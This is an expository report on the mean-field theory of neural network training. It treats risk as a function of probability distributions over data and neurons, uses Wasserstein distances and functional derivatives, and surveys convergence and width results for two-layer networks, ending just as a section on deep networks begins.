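# Training neural networks as optimisation over probability distributions, and how changes in the input distribution change the objective

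## Losses, distributions and how to differentiate with respect to them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the function's errors on a set of examples small. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats, often millions of times.

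Training uses two large collections, the examples and the parameters. The order of the examples does not matter, and in the simplest networks neither does the order of the parameters. In these cases only the share of the collection in each region matters, and a probability distribution records that share. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) lists data sets and the parameters of wide networks among the distributions that machine learning routinely handles.

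This description is useful when the data change. Suppose we train a network to read X-rays from one hospital and then use it in another, where the patients are older and the scanner makes every image slightly brighter. We now average the error over a different distribution. To work out how much the average changes, and whether a different network would now be best, we need a calculus for functions whose argument is a probability distribution. This calculus requires only a few definitions.

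### The risk as a function of two distributions

Take a network with a single hidden layer of N units, called neurons. Neuron i forms the inner product of the input x with a weight vector wᵢ, passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ (the activation function), and multiplies by an output weight aᵢ. A common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network's output is the average over its neurons:

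f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x).

Swapping two neurons, weights and all, leaves the output unchanged. It follows, as Aminian, Cohen and Szpruch (2023), in *Mean-field Analysis of Generalization Errors*, observe, that only the joint distribution of the pairs (aᵢ, wᵢ) matters. Call this distribution m. It consists of N equal point masses, one at the parameters of each neuron, and the output is an average over it:

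f(x) = ∫ a σ(w · x) m(da, dw).

The integral still makes sense when m is a smooth distribution with no individual neurons, which we can think of as a network of infinite width.

An example z = (x, y) is an input together with its correct label. The loss ℓ(m, z) measures the network's error on that one example; for numerical labels a usual choice is the squared error (f(x) − y)². Write ν for the distribution of examples, which is a joint distribution of inputs and labels. The risk is the average loss:

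R(m, ν) = ∫ ℓ(m, z) ν(dz).

When ν is the true distribution that the network will face in use, R is the population risk. Nobody knows that distribution for a real task, so training relies on a sample of n examples z₁, …, zₙ, usually modelled as independent draws from it. The sample is a distribution too. Call it νₙ, with a point mass of weight 1/n at each example. Integrating against νₙ just averages over the sample, so

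R(m, νₙ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(m, zᵢ),

which is the empirical risk, the number that training actually lowers. The population risk and the empirical risk are therefore one function R at two values of its second argument. Sampling error and a change of hospital are both changes in ν.

For a fixed network, R is linear in ν. If ν is a mixture, a share 1 − ε of ν₀ and a share ε of ν₁, then

R(m, (1 − ε)ν₀ + εν₁) = (1 − ε) R(m, ν₀) + ε R(m, ν₁).

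A classifier with average loss 0.2 on cats and 0.6 on dogs has risk 0.3 on a population that is three quarters cats and one quarter dogs. Once a network's parameters are fixed, each example has one loss, whatever the network's depth or design. The risk is the average of these losses over the distribution of examples, so it is linear in that distribution.

The argument requires the loss on an example to depend on that example alone, which is not true of some training methods. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network by the mean and spread of the current batch, so during training the output for one image depends on the others in its batch. Once training ends, it usually switches to stored statistics, and the average loss is then linear in ν again. Contrastive losses score pairs of examples, which makes the average loss quadratic in ν.

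In m the risk is generally not linear. Suppose the label is 1, and two networks predict 0 and 2. Each has a squared error of 1. Mix their neurons half and half and the combined network predicts 1, with an error of 0, where a linear function would give 1. (For the squared error the risk is still convex in m, a fact on which much of the theory of wide networks rests.)

### Three meanings of "mean field"

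Papers that write networks in terms of distributions often call the approach "mean-field". The term comes from physics, where it means replacing the many forces that particles exert on each other with their average effect. In machine learning it has at least three uses, and readers can easily mistake a theorem about one for a theorem about another.

In the theory of two-layer networks, the particles are neurons. A neuron affects the training of the others only through the network's output, which is an average over all neurons. As the width grows, each neuron's influence becomes negligible, and the distribution m of the neurons is enough to describe the network. This is the mean-field limit, and "mean field" on its own refers to it in this report.

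E, Han and Li (2018), in *A Mean-Field Optimal Control Formulation of Deep Learning*, use "mean-field" to refer to the data. They idealise a very deep network as a differential equation that carries each input from the first layer to the last, and treat training as a control problem in which one set of weights must steer a whole population of inputs towards their labels. The best weights then depend on the distribution of that population, which they write μ₀ and which is ν in the notation above. They acknowledge that the term fits only loosely, because once the weights are fixed, one example's path through the layers does not depend on any other example. In a true mean-field system, the population would enter the equations of motion directly, as they say it does with batch normalisation.

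Research on signal propagation also uses the term "mean field", but for wide networks with random weights before any training. It studies how the size of a signal, or the similarity of two inputs, changes from layer to layer, and the results help engineers choose the scale of the starting weights. It does not involve minimising R.

### How far apart two distributions are

We need a distance between distributions to say whether a change in ν is small. The Wasserstein distance fits best here. It is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other, and it goes back to a problem Gaspard Monge posed in 1781, how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least effort.

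Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, define it through couplings. A coupling γ of ν and ν′ is a transport plan: it lists how much mass goes from each point z to each point z′, in such a way that the departures add up to ν and the arrivals to ν′. For any p ≥ 1,

W_p(ν, ν′) = min over couplings γ of ( ∫ ‖z − z′‖ᵖ γ(dz, dz′) )^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the average distance, while p = 2 gives more weight to long distances. W₁ is never larger than W₂.

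Ignoring labels, suppose ν puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1 on the real line, and ν′ is ν shifted right by 0.1, with half its mass at 0.1 and half at 1.1. There are two one-to-one pairings of these points. Sending 0 to 0.1 and 1 to 1.1 moves the mass an average distance of 0.1, while sending 0 to 1.1 and 1 to 0.1 moves it an average of (1.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1. Plans that split the masses have average distances between these two, so W₁(ν, ν′) = 0.1.

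Suppose instead that the points stay at 0 and 1 but their weights change from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4. A map that sends each point to a single destination cannot produce this change, because it moves each point's weight of 0.5 as a whole. The definition therefore allows plans that split mass. The optimal plan moves 0.1 of the mass from 1 to 0, a distance of 1, so W₁ is again 0.1.

The two changes look equally large by this measure but differ by others. Total variation is the smallest share of the probability mass that must move, regardless of how far it moves.

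| Change to ν | New distribution | W₁ | W₂ | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift both points by 0.1 | ½ at 0.1, ½ at 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Change the weights | 0.6 at 0, 0.4 at 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

The shift has the largest possible total variation because the old and new points do not overlap, and a shift of a millionth would have the same value. Total variation is therefore a poor measure of small distortions of the inputs. It is also a poor way to compare a sample with its source. When the true distribution ν is continuous, no finite sample overlaps with it, so the total variation between νₙ and ν is 1 however large n is. Chewi and colleagues give this as a reason why statisticians prefer Wasserstein distances for this comparison. They also recall that W₁ equals the largest difference that a change of distribution can make to the average of any function with slope at most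 1, so a bound on W₁ can be turned into a bound on a risk.

### Reweighting and moving

The two rows of the table show the two ways of perturbing a data distribution. Reweighting changes how often each example occurs, while moving changes the inputs but keeps each one's label and weight. The older patients in the second hospital are an example of reweighting, and the brighter scanner is an example of moving.

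Erny (2025), in *The first Fundamental Theorem of Calculus for functions defined on Wasserstein space*, sets the two side by side in formulas. To reweight ν a little, mix in a small amount of mass at a point x:

(1 − ε)ν + εδₓ,

where δₓ is a point mass at x. The second row of the table has this form, with x = 0 and ε = 0.2. The point x may also be new, so reweighting covers the arrival of examples that had never occurred before. To move ν a little, choose a direction and speed v(z) for every point z and send z to z + εv(z). When ν is a distribution of labelled examples, v has no component along the label. The first row of the table is a move with v = 1 everywhere and ε = 0.1.

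Including labels changes the distances slightly. Suppose the point at 0 has label 0 and the point at 1 has label 1, and we measure distance on the pairs (x, y). The distance for the shift is still 0.1, since no label changes. The distance for the reweighting rises to about 0.14, because the mass moved from one example to the other must also cross the gap between their labels.

Moving the points of a finite sample is entirely different from reweighting them, because a small move takes every point to a place that had no mass before, and reweighting the old points can't put mass there. For a smooth density the distinction is less sharp. Shifting a bell curve slightly to the right lowers it a little on the left and raises it a little on the right, which could equally well be described as reweighting. The calculus of derivatives uses this overlap.

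### The functional derivative

Let U be a function that assigns a number to each distribution, such as its mean, its variance, or the risk of a fixed network. Its functional derivative at ν, written δU/δν, is a function of a point x: the rate at which U changes when one mixes in a little mass at x,

δU/δν(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [ U((1 − ε)ν + εδₓ) − U(ν) ] / ε.

(The δ in δU/δν is unrelated to the δ of a point mass, though both notations are standard.) Probability mass always totals one, so adding mass in one place means removing it elsewhere, and only differences between the derivative's values matter. Many authors therefore define the derivative only up to an additive constant. The limit above fixes the constant, and for well-behaved U the derivative then averages to zero over ν.

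Aminian and colleagues use a stronger definition, which recovers the whole change from ν to ν′ by adding up small steps along the mixtures between them:

U(ν′) − U(ν) = ∫₀¹ ∫ δU/δν(ν + λ(ν′ − ν), x) (ν′ − ν)(dx) dλ.

The first argument of the derivative is the mixture where we evaluate it. The limit covers only one direction at a time, like a partial derivative, and partial derivatives can exist without giving a linear approximation that is good in all directions together. Erny proves that, for distributions on the real line with a finite mean, the limit does give such an approximation if it exists and its slope in x varies continuously with both x and the distribution.

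Variance makes a good test, because it is not linear in ν. It equals the average of x² minus the square of the average of x. The first term contributes x² to the derivative. The second is a product of two equal averages, and the product rule gives −2x times the mean. For ν with half its mass at 0 and half at 1 the mean is ½ and the variance is 0.25, so

δU/δν(x) = x² − x.

At x = 2 this equals 2, so mixing in a small share ε of mass at 2 raises the variance by about 2ε. At 0 and at 1 it equals zero, so shifting weight between these two existing points does not change the variance to first order. For example, mixing in a share of 0.2 at either point gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and lowers the variance by only 0.01, to 0.24.

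The same function also gives the effect of moving mass. Take a point of weight p at x and push it a short distance h. The result is the same as removing p at x and adding p at x + h, so U changes by about

p [ δU/δν(x + h) − δU/δν(x) ] ≈ p h · ∇δU/δν(x).

The effect of moving mass is therefore the spatial gradient of the effect of adding it. Moving the mass along v changes U at the rate ∫ ∇δU/δν(x) · v(x) ν(dx). In the variance example, the gradient is 2x − 1, which is −1 at 0 and +1 at 1. Shifting both points right by 0.1 gives a predicted change of −0.05 + 0.05 = 0, which is correct because a shift doesn't change the variance. Pushing the points apart, to −0.1 and 1.1, gives a predicted increase of 0.1; the true variance is 0.36, an increase of 0.11. The derivative δU/δν is zero at both points but its gradient is not, so the variance is insensitive to a small reweighting of the two points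 but quite sensitive to moving them.

Bertucci (2026), in *Analysis on spaces of measures*, calls the two rates the vertical and the horizontal derivative. The short argument above needs extra conditions to become a theorem. The book's version assumes a bounded convex region with a smooth boundary, and a functional derivative whose gradient in x varies continuously with both x and the distribution. Without this smoothness in x, the rule can fail. Let U be the average of |x|, and let ν be a point mass at 0. The functional derivative exists and is |x|, but moving the mass by h in either direction raises U by |h|, which is not differentiable at h = 0. ReLU has the same kind of kink, so theorems that differentiate a network's risk along moves of its inputs usually assume a smooth activation function or need a separate argument for data that land on a kink.

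It also matters whether the function being averaged is bounded. In Bertucci's example, a distribution starts as a point mass at 0, and a share 1/n of the mass moves to a point at distance eⁿ. As n grows, the change tends to zero in total variation, but the average of x² goes to infinity. A very rare, extreme example can thus dominate an average, so results of this kind come with conditions on the tails of the data.

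For a fixed network m, the risk R(m, ν) is the average of the loss over ν, so its functional derivative with respect to ν at an example z is ℓ(m, z) − R(m, ν), the amount by which the loss on z exceeds the average loss. One can also differentiate R with respect to m. The gradient of that derivative in the space of neuron parameters gives the effect of moving neurons, which is what gradient descent does in a wide network.

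The effect of a change in ν depends on what stays fixed. If the network stays fixed, only the average over examples changes, and the quantity of interest is the resulting change in R(m, ν). If the network can be chosen afresh for each ν, the relevant quantity is the lowest risk that any admissible network can reach, usually with a penalty on complicated networks added to the risk. Both that minimum and the network that attains it change with ν. When a network is trained on a sample, the sample determines which network training produces, but the true distribution determines how well that network performs in use. Replacing one example in the sample moves a mass of 1/n in νₙ from one point to another. Aminian and colleagues base their analysis of generalisation on how strongly the trained network reacts to this replacement.

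## Two-layer networks as a distribution of neurons

Each step of gradient descent moves every neuron slightly. Only the neurons' distribution m affects the output, so we can describe training by the path m takes. Several groups derived the equation for this path at about the same time, including Chizat and Bach (2018) in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* and Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*.

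### From gradient descent to a flow of neurons

Write θ = (a, w) for all the parameters of one neuron, θᵢ for those of neuron i, and φ(θ, x) = a σ(w · x) for a neuron's contribution, so that f(x) = ∫ φ(θ, x) m(dθ). With the squared error, the risk is R(m, ν) = ∫ (f(x) − y)² ν(dx, dy). To differentiate it with respect to m, mix in a small share ε of neurons at θ. The output at x changes by ε(φ(θ, x) − f(x)), so the squared error on the example (x, y) changes by about 2ε(f(x) − y)(φ(θ, x) − f(x)). Now average over ν. The term that does not involve θ is a constant, and we can drop it. This leaves

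g(θ) = 2 ∫ (f(x) − y) φ(θ, x) ν(dx, dy),

which is the functional derivative δR/δm. The lower g(θ) is, the more it helps to add neurons at θ.

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the risk with respect to the position of a single neuron. Neuron i has weight 1/N in the average, so this derivative is (1/N) ∇g(θᵢ). The factor 1/N would make wide networks train very slowly, and the mean-field theory compensates by multiplying the step size by N. When the steps are small, every neuron then moves with velocity

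v(θ) = −∇g(θ) = −2 ∫ (f(x) − y) ∇_θ φ(θ, x) ν(dx, dy).

All neurons share this velocity field.

To get an equation for m, take any smooth function h of the parameters and average it over the neurons. The average changes at the rate (1/N) Σᵢ ∇h(θᵢ) · v(θᵢ), which equals ∫ ∇h · v dm. Mathematicians write this statement, for all h at once, as the continuity equation

∂m/∂t = −div(m v).

The density of a moving fluid obeys the same equation, because the amount of fluid in a region changes only by what flows across its boundary.

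Nothing so far requires N to be large. Chizat and Bach study the limit of large N under smoothness and growth conditions on φ. They prove that if the starting distributions of wider and wider networks converge to some m₀ in the Wasserstein distance W₂, then their training paths converge to the unique solution of the continuity equation that starts from m₀, called the mean-field limit. Drawing the starting neurons independently from m₀, which is close to what practitioners do, satisfies the condition on the starting distributions.

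Along the flow the risk falls at the rate ∫ |v|² dm. The flow is also steepest descent in a precise sense, which explains the name Wasserstein gradient flow. Over a short time τ, the distribution moves from m to approximately the m′ that minimises

R(m′, ν) + W₂(m′, m)² / (2τ).

The second term charges for the distance the neurons travel, so the network takes the cheapest route to a lower risk.

### Where the data enter

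The velocity v(θ) of a neuron at θ is an average over the data distribution ν. Each example (x, y) contributes −2(f(x) − y) ∇_θ φ(θ, x), which is zero if the network already fits the example exactly. For a different loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output replaces 2(f(x) − y).

For a fixed m, the velocity is linear in ν, as the risk is. Reweighting the data therefore changes the weight on each example's contribution to the velocity, while moving an input changes the contribution itself, through both the error f(x) − y and the gradient of φ.

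A small network shows both effects. Let each neuron have one parameter θ and output θ²x, and let S be the average of θ² over the neurons, so that f(x) = Sx. An example (x, y) contributes 4θx(y − Sx) to a neuron's velocity. If ν is the single example x = 1, y = 1, then v(θ) = 4θ(1 − S), and training stops when S = 1. If we then move the input from 1 to 1.1 and keep its label, the velocity is at first −0.44θ, and the neurons shrink until S is about 0.91. If we instead keep the input at 1 and replace a 0.1 share of ν with the example x = 1, y = 3, the velocity is at first 0.8θ, and the neurons grow until S = 1.2.

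Mei and colleagues separate the role of the data further by expanding the square. The velocity becomes −2∇[V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) m(dθ′)], where

V(θ) = −∫ y φ(θ, x) ν(dx, dy) and U(θ, θ′) = ∫ φ(θ, x) φ(θ′, x) ν(dx, dy).

V attracts neurons to positions where their output correlates with the labels, and U repels neurons from each other when their outputs on the data are similar. Labels appear only in V, so changing only the labels leaves the repulsion the same, whereas changing the input distribution generally alters both functions. A network trains in exactly the same way on two data distributions that have the same V and U.

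The distribution m can also inherit symmetries from the data. For example, if rotating the inputs leaves ν unchanged and m starts out rotationally symmetric, it stays so throughout training. No finite set of neurons has this symmetry in two or more dimensions, so the simplification exists only in the limit of infinitely many neurons.

The correct ν in the formula depends on the training procedure. Mei and colleagues assume that training never reuses an example, so each step uses a fresh draw from the true distribution and the limiting dynamics lower the population risk. If training instead makes many passes over the same n examples, the velocity depends on their empirical distribution νₙ.

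### Convex in m, but not in the weights

In the earlier case of a single example x = 1, y = 1, a neuron outputs θ² and the target is 1. A network whose neurons all have weight −1 has loss 0, and so does one whose neurons all have weight +1. Averaging the parameters of these two networks gives every neuron weight 0, so the output is 0 and the loss is 1. Pooling their neurons, so that half have weight −1 and half have weight +1, gives an output of 1 and a loss of 0. The loss (θ² − 1)² has a hump between its two minima as a function of the weight, but the loss has no hump as a function of m.

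The output of a pooled network is the average of the two networks' outputs, because f is linear in m. The squared error is convex in the output, so the pooled network's risk is at most the average of the two risks. This bound holds for every activation function, every ν and every loss that is convex in the output.

Mei and colleagues explain why gradient descent on a wide network need not find the minimum, even though R is convex in m. Convexity in m concerns mixtures, which reweight the neurons, as one can reweight data, by removing mass in one place and adding it in another. Gradient descent can only move neurons continuously. If the neurons form two separate clusters, no mass passes from one to the other as long as the clusters stay apart.

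The example has a trap of this kind. If all neurons start at 0, then v = 4θ(1 − S) = 0, so they never move and the loss stays at 1. Replacing a share ε of them by neurons at θ = 1 would lower the loss to (1 − ε)². In general, the flow stops when the gradient of g is zero at every neuron's position, but m is optimal only if every neuron is at a global minimum of g. At the trap, g(θ) = −2θ², which has zero gradient at θ = 0 but is lower everywhere else.

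Training succeeds from every other start. S obeys dS/dt = 8S(1 − S), so a network that starts at S = 0.01 reaches S = 0.99 at about t = 1.15. For real networks, the question is which starting distributions avoid the traps.

### Conditions for reaching the global minimum

Chizat and Bach answer this question for networks where multiplying all of a neuron's parameters by a positive number c multiplies its contribution, and any penalty on the weights, by c². The neuron θ² and the ReLU neuron a max(w · x, 0) both scale this way. The loss must be convex and smooth in the output, and φ must be differentiable with a locally Lipschitz derivative. The starting distribution m₀ must have bounded support that separates a small sphere around the origin from a larger one, meaning that every continuous path between the spheres hits the support. A uniform distribution on a sphere between the two satisfies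 this condition, but a finite number of neurons can't in two or more dimensions. A technical regularity condition also excludes artificial constructions. Under these assumptions, if m_t converges in W₂ as training time goes to infinity, its limit is a global minimiser. The risk of networks with N neurons then approaches the same minimum as N and the training time grow, whichever grows faster.

This result depends on the scaling property, which means that g(θ) also scales as the square of the distance from the origin along each ray. If the flow settled at a distribution that was not optimal, g would be negative along some ray. A neuron near that ray would then move away from the origin exponentially fast, so the flow could not have settled there. The separation condition guarantees that some neuron is near every ray, and Chizat and Bach show that the flow preserves this condition.

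They prove a similar theorem for neurons a σ(w · x + b) with a bounded activation function, such as the sigmoid. The output of these neurons is proportional to a, but not to w or b. A suitable initial distribution has a = 0 for every neuron and spreads w and b over the whole space. This version needs an extra condition on how φ behaves for very large weights.

The main weakness of both theorems is that they assume m_t converges. Chizat and Bach think it would rarely fail to converge, but they could not rule this out. The theorems also give no convergence rate or required width. In Chizat and Bach's numerical example with ReLU neurons, a network with 4 neurons generated the labels. Training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100, so the infinite-width limit predicted the outcome well at modest widths, at least in this two-dimensional problem.

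The theorem does not strictly cover that example. ReLU has a kink, which makes the velocity discontinuous, and Chizat and Bach could prove the result for ReLU only after rewriting the parameters so that each weight enters as its signed square and the output signs are fixed. Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-Layer ReLU-Networks*, treats standard ReLU. Because of the kink, the data distribution may not put much probability on or near any hyperplane. Any density that decays fast enough meets this condition, as does the uniform distribution on a sphere. A finite sample νₙ violates it, so this theorem is about the population risk. The loss must be convex with a bounded slope, though the squared error also works if the data are bounded. At the start, every neuron must satisfy a² ≤ |w|² + b², which training preserves, and there must be neurons in every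 open cone of directions that this inequality allows.

Under these conditions, Wojtowytsch proves that the risk converges to the lowest value that any function could reach on ν if and only if g converges, in which case its limit is zero. This result no longer requires the assumption that m converges. Limits of g always exist along suitable sequences of times, but nobody has shown in general that they are all the same. The result also relies on a technical condition that Wojtowytsch verifies for inputs of dimension 2 and expects to fail in some cases in dimension 8 and above. Without this condition, convergence to the lowest risk is equivalent to g converging to zero.

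### Adding noise

Random noise removes the need for a special start, because it kicks neurons out of traps. Noisy gradient descent adds a small Gaussian displacement to every neuron at every step, and usually a penalty r(θ) on large weights as well. Write u(θ) = g(θ) + r(θ) and let λ be the strength of the noise. The continuity equation gains a term that spreads the neurons out, the way heat spreads:

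∂m/∂t = div(m ∇u) + λ Δm.

This is again a Wasserstein gradient flow, now of the objective

F(m) = R(m, ν) + ∫ r dm + λ ∫ m log m.

The last term is λ times the negative entropy of m. It is infinite for point masses and small for spread-out distributions. Researchers call this training process mean-field Langevin dynamics.

F is strictly convex in m and has one minimiser m*, with density proportional to exp(−u(θ)/λ), where u depends on m*. Mei and colleagues prove that m_t converges to m* from every initial distribution with finite F. The proof requires neurons with bounded, smooth outputs and a quadratic penalty on the weights, but no scaling property or separation. However, m* does not generally minimise the penalised risk. Its penalised risk exceeds the lowest possible value by up to a constant times Dλ, where D is the number of parameters per neuron, so the noise must be weak to keep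 this excess small when neurons have many parameters.

How fast is the convergence? The usual tool is a logarithmic Sobolev inequality. Let KL(m ‖ μ) = ∫ log(m/μ) dm be the relative entropy, a measure of how far m is from μ. A distribution μ satisfies the inequality with constant α if

KL(m ‖ μ) ≤ (1/2α) ∫ |∇ log(m/μ)|² dm for every m.

Let μ be the distribution m̂ with density proportional to exp(−u/λ), where u is computed from the current m. The objective falls at the rate λ² ∫ |∇ log(m/m̂)|² dm, and the log-Sobolev inequality shows that this rate is at least 2αλ² KL(m ‖ m̂). Because F is convex in m, F(m) − F(m*) ≤ λ KL(m ‖ m̂). The objective therefore falls at a rate of at least 2αλ (F(m) − F(m*)). This is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality for distributions, meaning that the squared gradient is at least a constant times the excess loss. It follows that the excess F(m) − F(m*) shrinks at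 least as fast as e^(−2αλt).

*Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and Yu, 2022) reports that Hu, Ren, Šiška and Szpruch proved an exponential rate in 2019, but only for sufficiently strong regularisation, and so without using the convexity. In 2022, Chizat, and separately Nitanda and colleagues, used the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, assuming that each neuron's contribution is bounded and smooth in its parameters. An ordinary neuron a σ(w · x) with a trainable output weight violates this assumption because a can be arbitrarily large. Zhang and colleagues recover the ordinary network by choosing a penalty r that grows at a suitable rate. They still require a smooth activation function and a loss with a bounded slope, but the penalty can be arbitrarily weak.

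Exponential convergence can still be slow if α is tiny. When u has two valleys with a ridge of height H between them, α is of order e^(−H/λ), because a neuron crosses the ridge only after a rare sequence of kicks. Mei and colleagues expect the training time to grow exponentially with D in general, though not in every problem.

### The limit compared with actual training

Mei and colleagues also checked the equation against ordinary stochastic gradient descent, using artificial data for which they could solve the equation numerically. The two classes were Gaussian clouds with the same centre, one with standard deviation 1 + Δ in every direction and the other with 1 − Δ, so a straight boundary can't separate them. Rotation leaves each cloud unchanged, so the limit reduces to an equation for the distribution of a single number, the length of a neuron's weight vector.

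The experiment used Δ = 0.8, 40 input dimensions and 800 neurons, and ran for 10 million training steps. Histograms of the lengths of the 800 weight vectors after 1,000 steps, 4 million steps and 10 million steps lay close to the curves from the equation. The final risk also agreed with the minimum of R over m for a range of Δ. According to the theory, in high dimensions the best m spreads the weight vectors evenly over one sphere for Δ up to about 0.47, and a single sphere is no longer optimal for larger Δ.

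A harder version used inputs with 320 dimensions, only 60 of which distinguished the classes, and ReLU neurons with trainable output weights and offsets. The risk stayed flat for long stretches between drops. The equation reproduced these plateaus and agreed well with training for about the first million steps.

They also used the theory to construct a case where training fails. They chose an activation function that first dips and then rises, for which a point mass at zero weights attracts all neurons that start near it. With 800 neurons and Δ = 0.5, training reached a low risk when the weight vectors started with length about 0.4. When they started with length about 0.1, the weights ended near zero and the error rate was 0.5, no better than guessing. The equation matched both runs. These neurons have no output weight and lack the scaling property, so the theorem of Chizat and Bach does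 not apply to them.

The evidence is good but narrow, since all the data were Gaussian and most results came from single runs. Still, the agreement was already close with 800 neurons in 320 dimensions, which is far from infinite width.

### How wide, and for how long?

Mei and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a finite network and the limit. For step size ε and total training time T, the difference in risk is at most of order

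e^(CT) √(max(1/N, ε)) · √(D + log(N/ε)),

with high probability, for bounded activation functions and labels and a constant C that does not depend on N or D. The dependence on width is mild, but the factor e^(CT) is not. It comes from a worst case in which small random differences between the networks keep growing throughout training. Taken literally, the bound asks for a width that grows exponentially with the training time.

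Chewi, Rigollet and Yan (2025) argue in *Gaussian mixture layers for neural networks* that following the limit with ordinary neurons often takes a "prohibitively large width". They instead restrict m to a mixture of a few Gaussian distributions and train the means and spreads of these. With 20 components, the test error was about 2.77% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and about 12.13% on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). An ordinary two-layer network reached similar errors, and its test-error curves were almost the same with 100, 500 and 1,000 neurons. Test error on these easy tasks therefore hardly depends on width, but this does not prove that the networks were close to the limit in other respects. The Gaussian mixtures moved quite differently from ordinary neurons during training.

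Recent theory has weakened the width objection considerably. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, bound the gap between a finite and an infinite network for all training times at once, without noise. "Propagation of chaos" means that neurons which start independent stay nearly independent in a wide network, even though they interact. In the equation for this gap, the term that can amplify differences comes from the curvature of φ and is multiplied by the network's remaining error, so the total amplification stays bounded if the error disappears fast enough.

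The bound assumes that the excess loss of the infinite network falls at least as fast as t^(−c), and that the integral of its square root over all time is at most of order log d, where d is the input dimension. Under these and some regularity conditions, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the N-neuron and infinite networks is at most a polynomial in d times N^(−min(1, c/6)) at every time. The dependence on N is N^(−1/2) for c = 3 and 1/N for c ≥ 6. The same argument covers finite samples and finite step sizes. If the infinite network's loss falls faster than t^(−2), the number of neurons, examples and steps needed to reach a loss of ε is at most polynomial in d and 1/ε. Glasgow and Bruna report that the loss fell this fast in many of their synthetic examples when the distribution of neurons behind the target was smooth enough.

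For noisy training, Arnese and Lacker (2026), in *Sharp Propagation of Chaos for Mean Field Langevin Dynamics, Control, and Games*, show that the relative entropy between the joint distribution of k of the N neurons and that of k independent draws from the limit is of order k²/N², the best possible rate. Older coupling arguments give an error of order k/N in squared Wasserstein distance. For a fixed training time, the new bound mainly requires a smooth velocity and a start with light tails, but its constant grows exponentially with time. A bound for all times requires weak interaction between neurons and an objective that is strongly convex along paths that move neurons. The risk alone is not convex in this sense. In the example above, moving all neurons from −1 to +1 takes the loss from 0 up to 1 and back. A strong penalty on the weights can supply the convexity, but it changes the best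 network.

*Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (Descours and Lacour, 2026) shows that, at any fixed training time, outputs, losses and other smooth functions of m vary around their limits like a Gaussian with standard deviation proportional to 1/√N. A network four times as wide therefore varies half as much. The variance comes from the random starting positions of the neurons and the random choice of examples in each training batch. The contribution from batches depends on how much the pushes from different examples in ν differ.

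The objection about time is harder to answer. Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, consider inputs spread uniformly over the unit cube in d dimensions and target functions with r continuous derivatives, where r < d/2. They prove that for some such target the population risk can't fall faster than

t^(−4r/(d − 2r)),

whatever the width and however many examples there are, if the activation function is Lipschitz. With d = 20 and r = 1 the exponent is 2/9, so cutting the risk by a factor of ten takes at least about 30,000 times as long. With r = 5 the exponent is 2, and the same improvement takes about three times as long.

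Gradient descent can move the neurons only a limited distance in a given time, because the risk falls at the rate ∫ |v|² dm and can't fall below zero. More exactly, W₂(m₀, m_t)² ≤ t (R(m₀, ν) − R(m_t, ν)). The average squared size of the weights therefore grows at most linearly in time, and a network with small weights approximates some functions badly, however many neurons it has.

This result also limits where the bound of Glasgow and Bruna applies. Their condition requires a loss that falls faster than t^(−2), and the exponent of Na and Yang exceeds 2 only if r > d/4, so the worst case violates the condition for rougher targets. But Na and Yang's result is about the worst target, not a typical one, and about inputs that fill the whole cube. In the Gaussian classification problem, Mei and colleagues prove that the network gets close to the lowest risk with a number of examples proportional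 to d. I take the two sets of results to mean that width is no longer the main obstacle to using the limit, and that training time depends on how well the target suits the network.

### Stopping early

Because of the travel budget, a network that stops training early has not moved far from its starting distribution m₀, so stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty on the distance from m₀. For a very short training time τ, this is the steepest-descent formula, with penalty W₂(m′, m₀)²/(2τ), which weakens as τ grows.

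*Implicit Regularization of Large Neural Networks via Mean-Field Formulation* (Acciaio, Heiss and colleagues, 2026) extends this to longer training times. It treats training as a control problem, in which a controller chooses a velocity field for the neurons to minimise a penalty on speed plus a second running penalty, with later penalties discounted. If the second penalty is the loss plus half its squared gradient, the optimal path is the gradient flow itself. The control problem splits at any time T into the parts before and after T, so the distribution m_T at which training stops minimises the discounted loss plus the smallest total penalty for moving from m₀ to m_T. The paper turns this smallest penalty into a new metric on distributions, a generalisation of W₂, which acts as a regulariser on m even though the training objective contains none. It bounds how the regulariser's strength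 depends on the stopping time, with and without noise, and from this derives a bound on the size of the weights.

### The kernel regime

How far neurons move during training depends on how the network is scaled. For the squared error, the output changes according to ∂f(x)/∂t = −2 ∫ K(x, x′)(f(x′) − y′) ν(dx′, dy′), where K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇_θ φ(θ, x) · ∇_θ φ(θ, x′) m(dθ) measures how much training on x′ changes the output at x. In the mean-field regime, K changes as m moves, so the network learns which features of the input matter. If we divide the sum over neurons by √N instead of N, each neuron needs to move only a distance of order 1/√N to fit the data. In a very wide network, m then barely changes, and K stays at its starting value, the neural tangent kernel. Chizat and Bach named this "lazy" training. It is much easier to analyse because the equation for the output becomes linear, and many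 proofs that wide networks reach zero training error exponentially fast rely on it. But a network with a fixed kernel is a linear model with fixed features, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it can't explain how networks learn features from data. Wojtowytsch adds that linear models suffer from the curse of dimensionality in approximation, which two-layer networks with moving neurons can avoid for suitable targets.

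## Deep networks as a flow of the data distribution through the layers

A two-layer network transforms each input once, and training moves only its neurons. In a deep network, an input passes through many layers, and each layer changes its representation a little. The distribution of the data therefore also flows, from layer to layer, and it follows an equation of the same form as the one for the neurons, with depth in place of training time.

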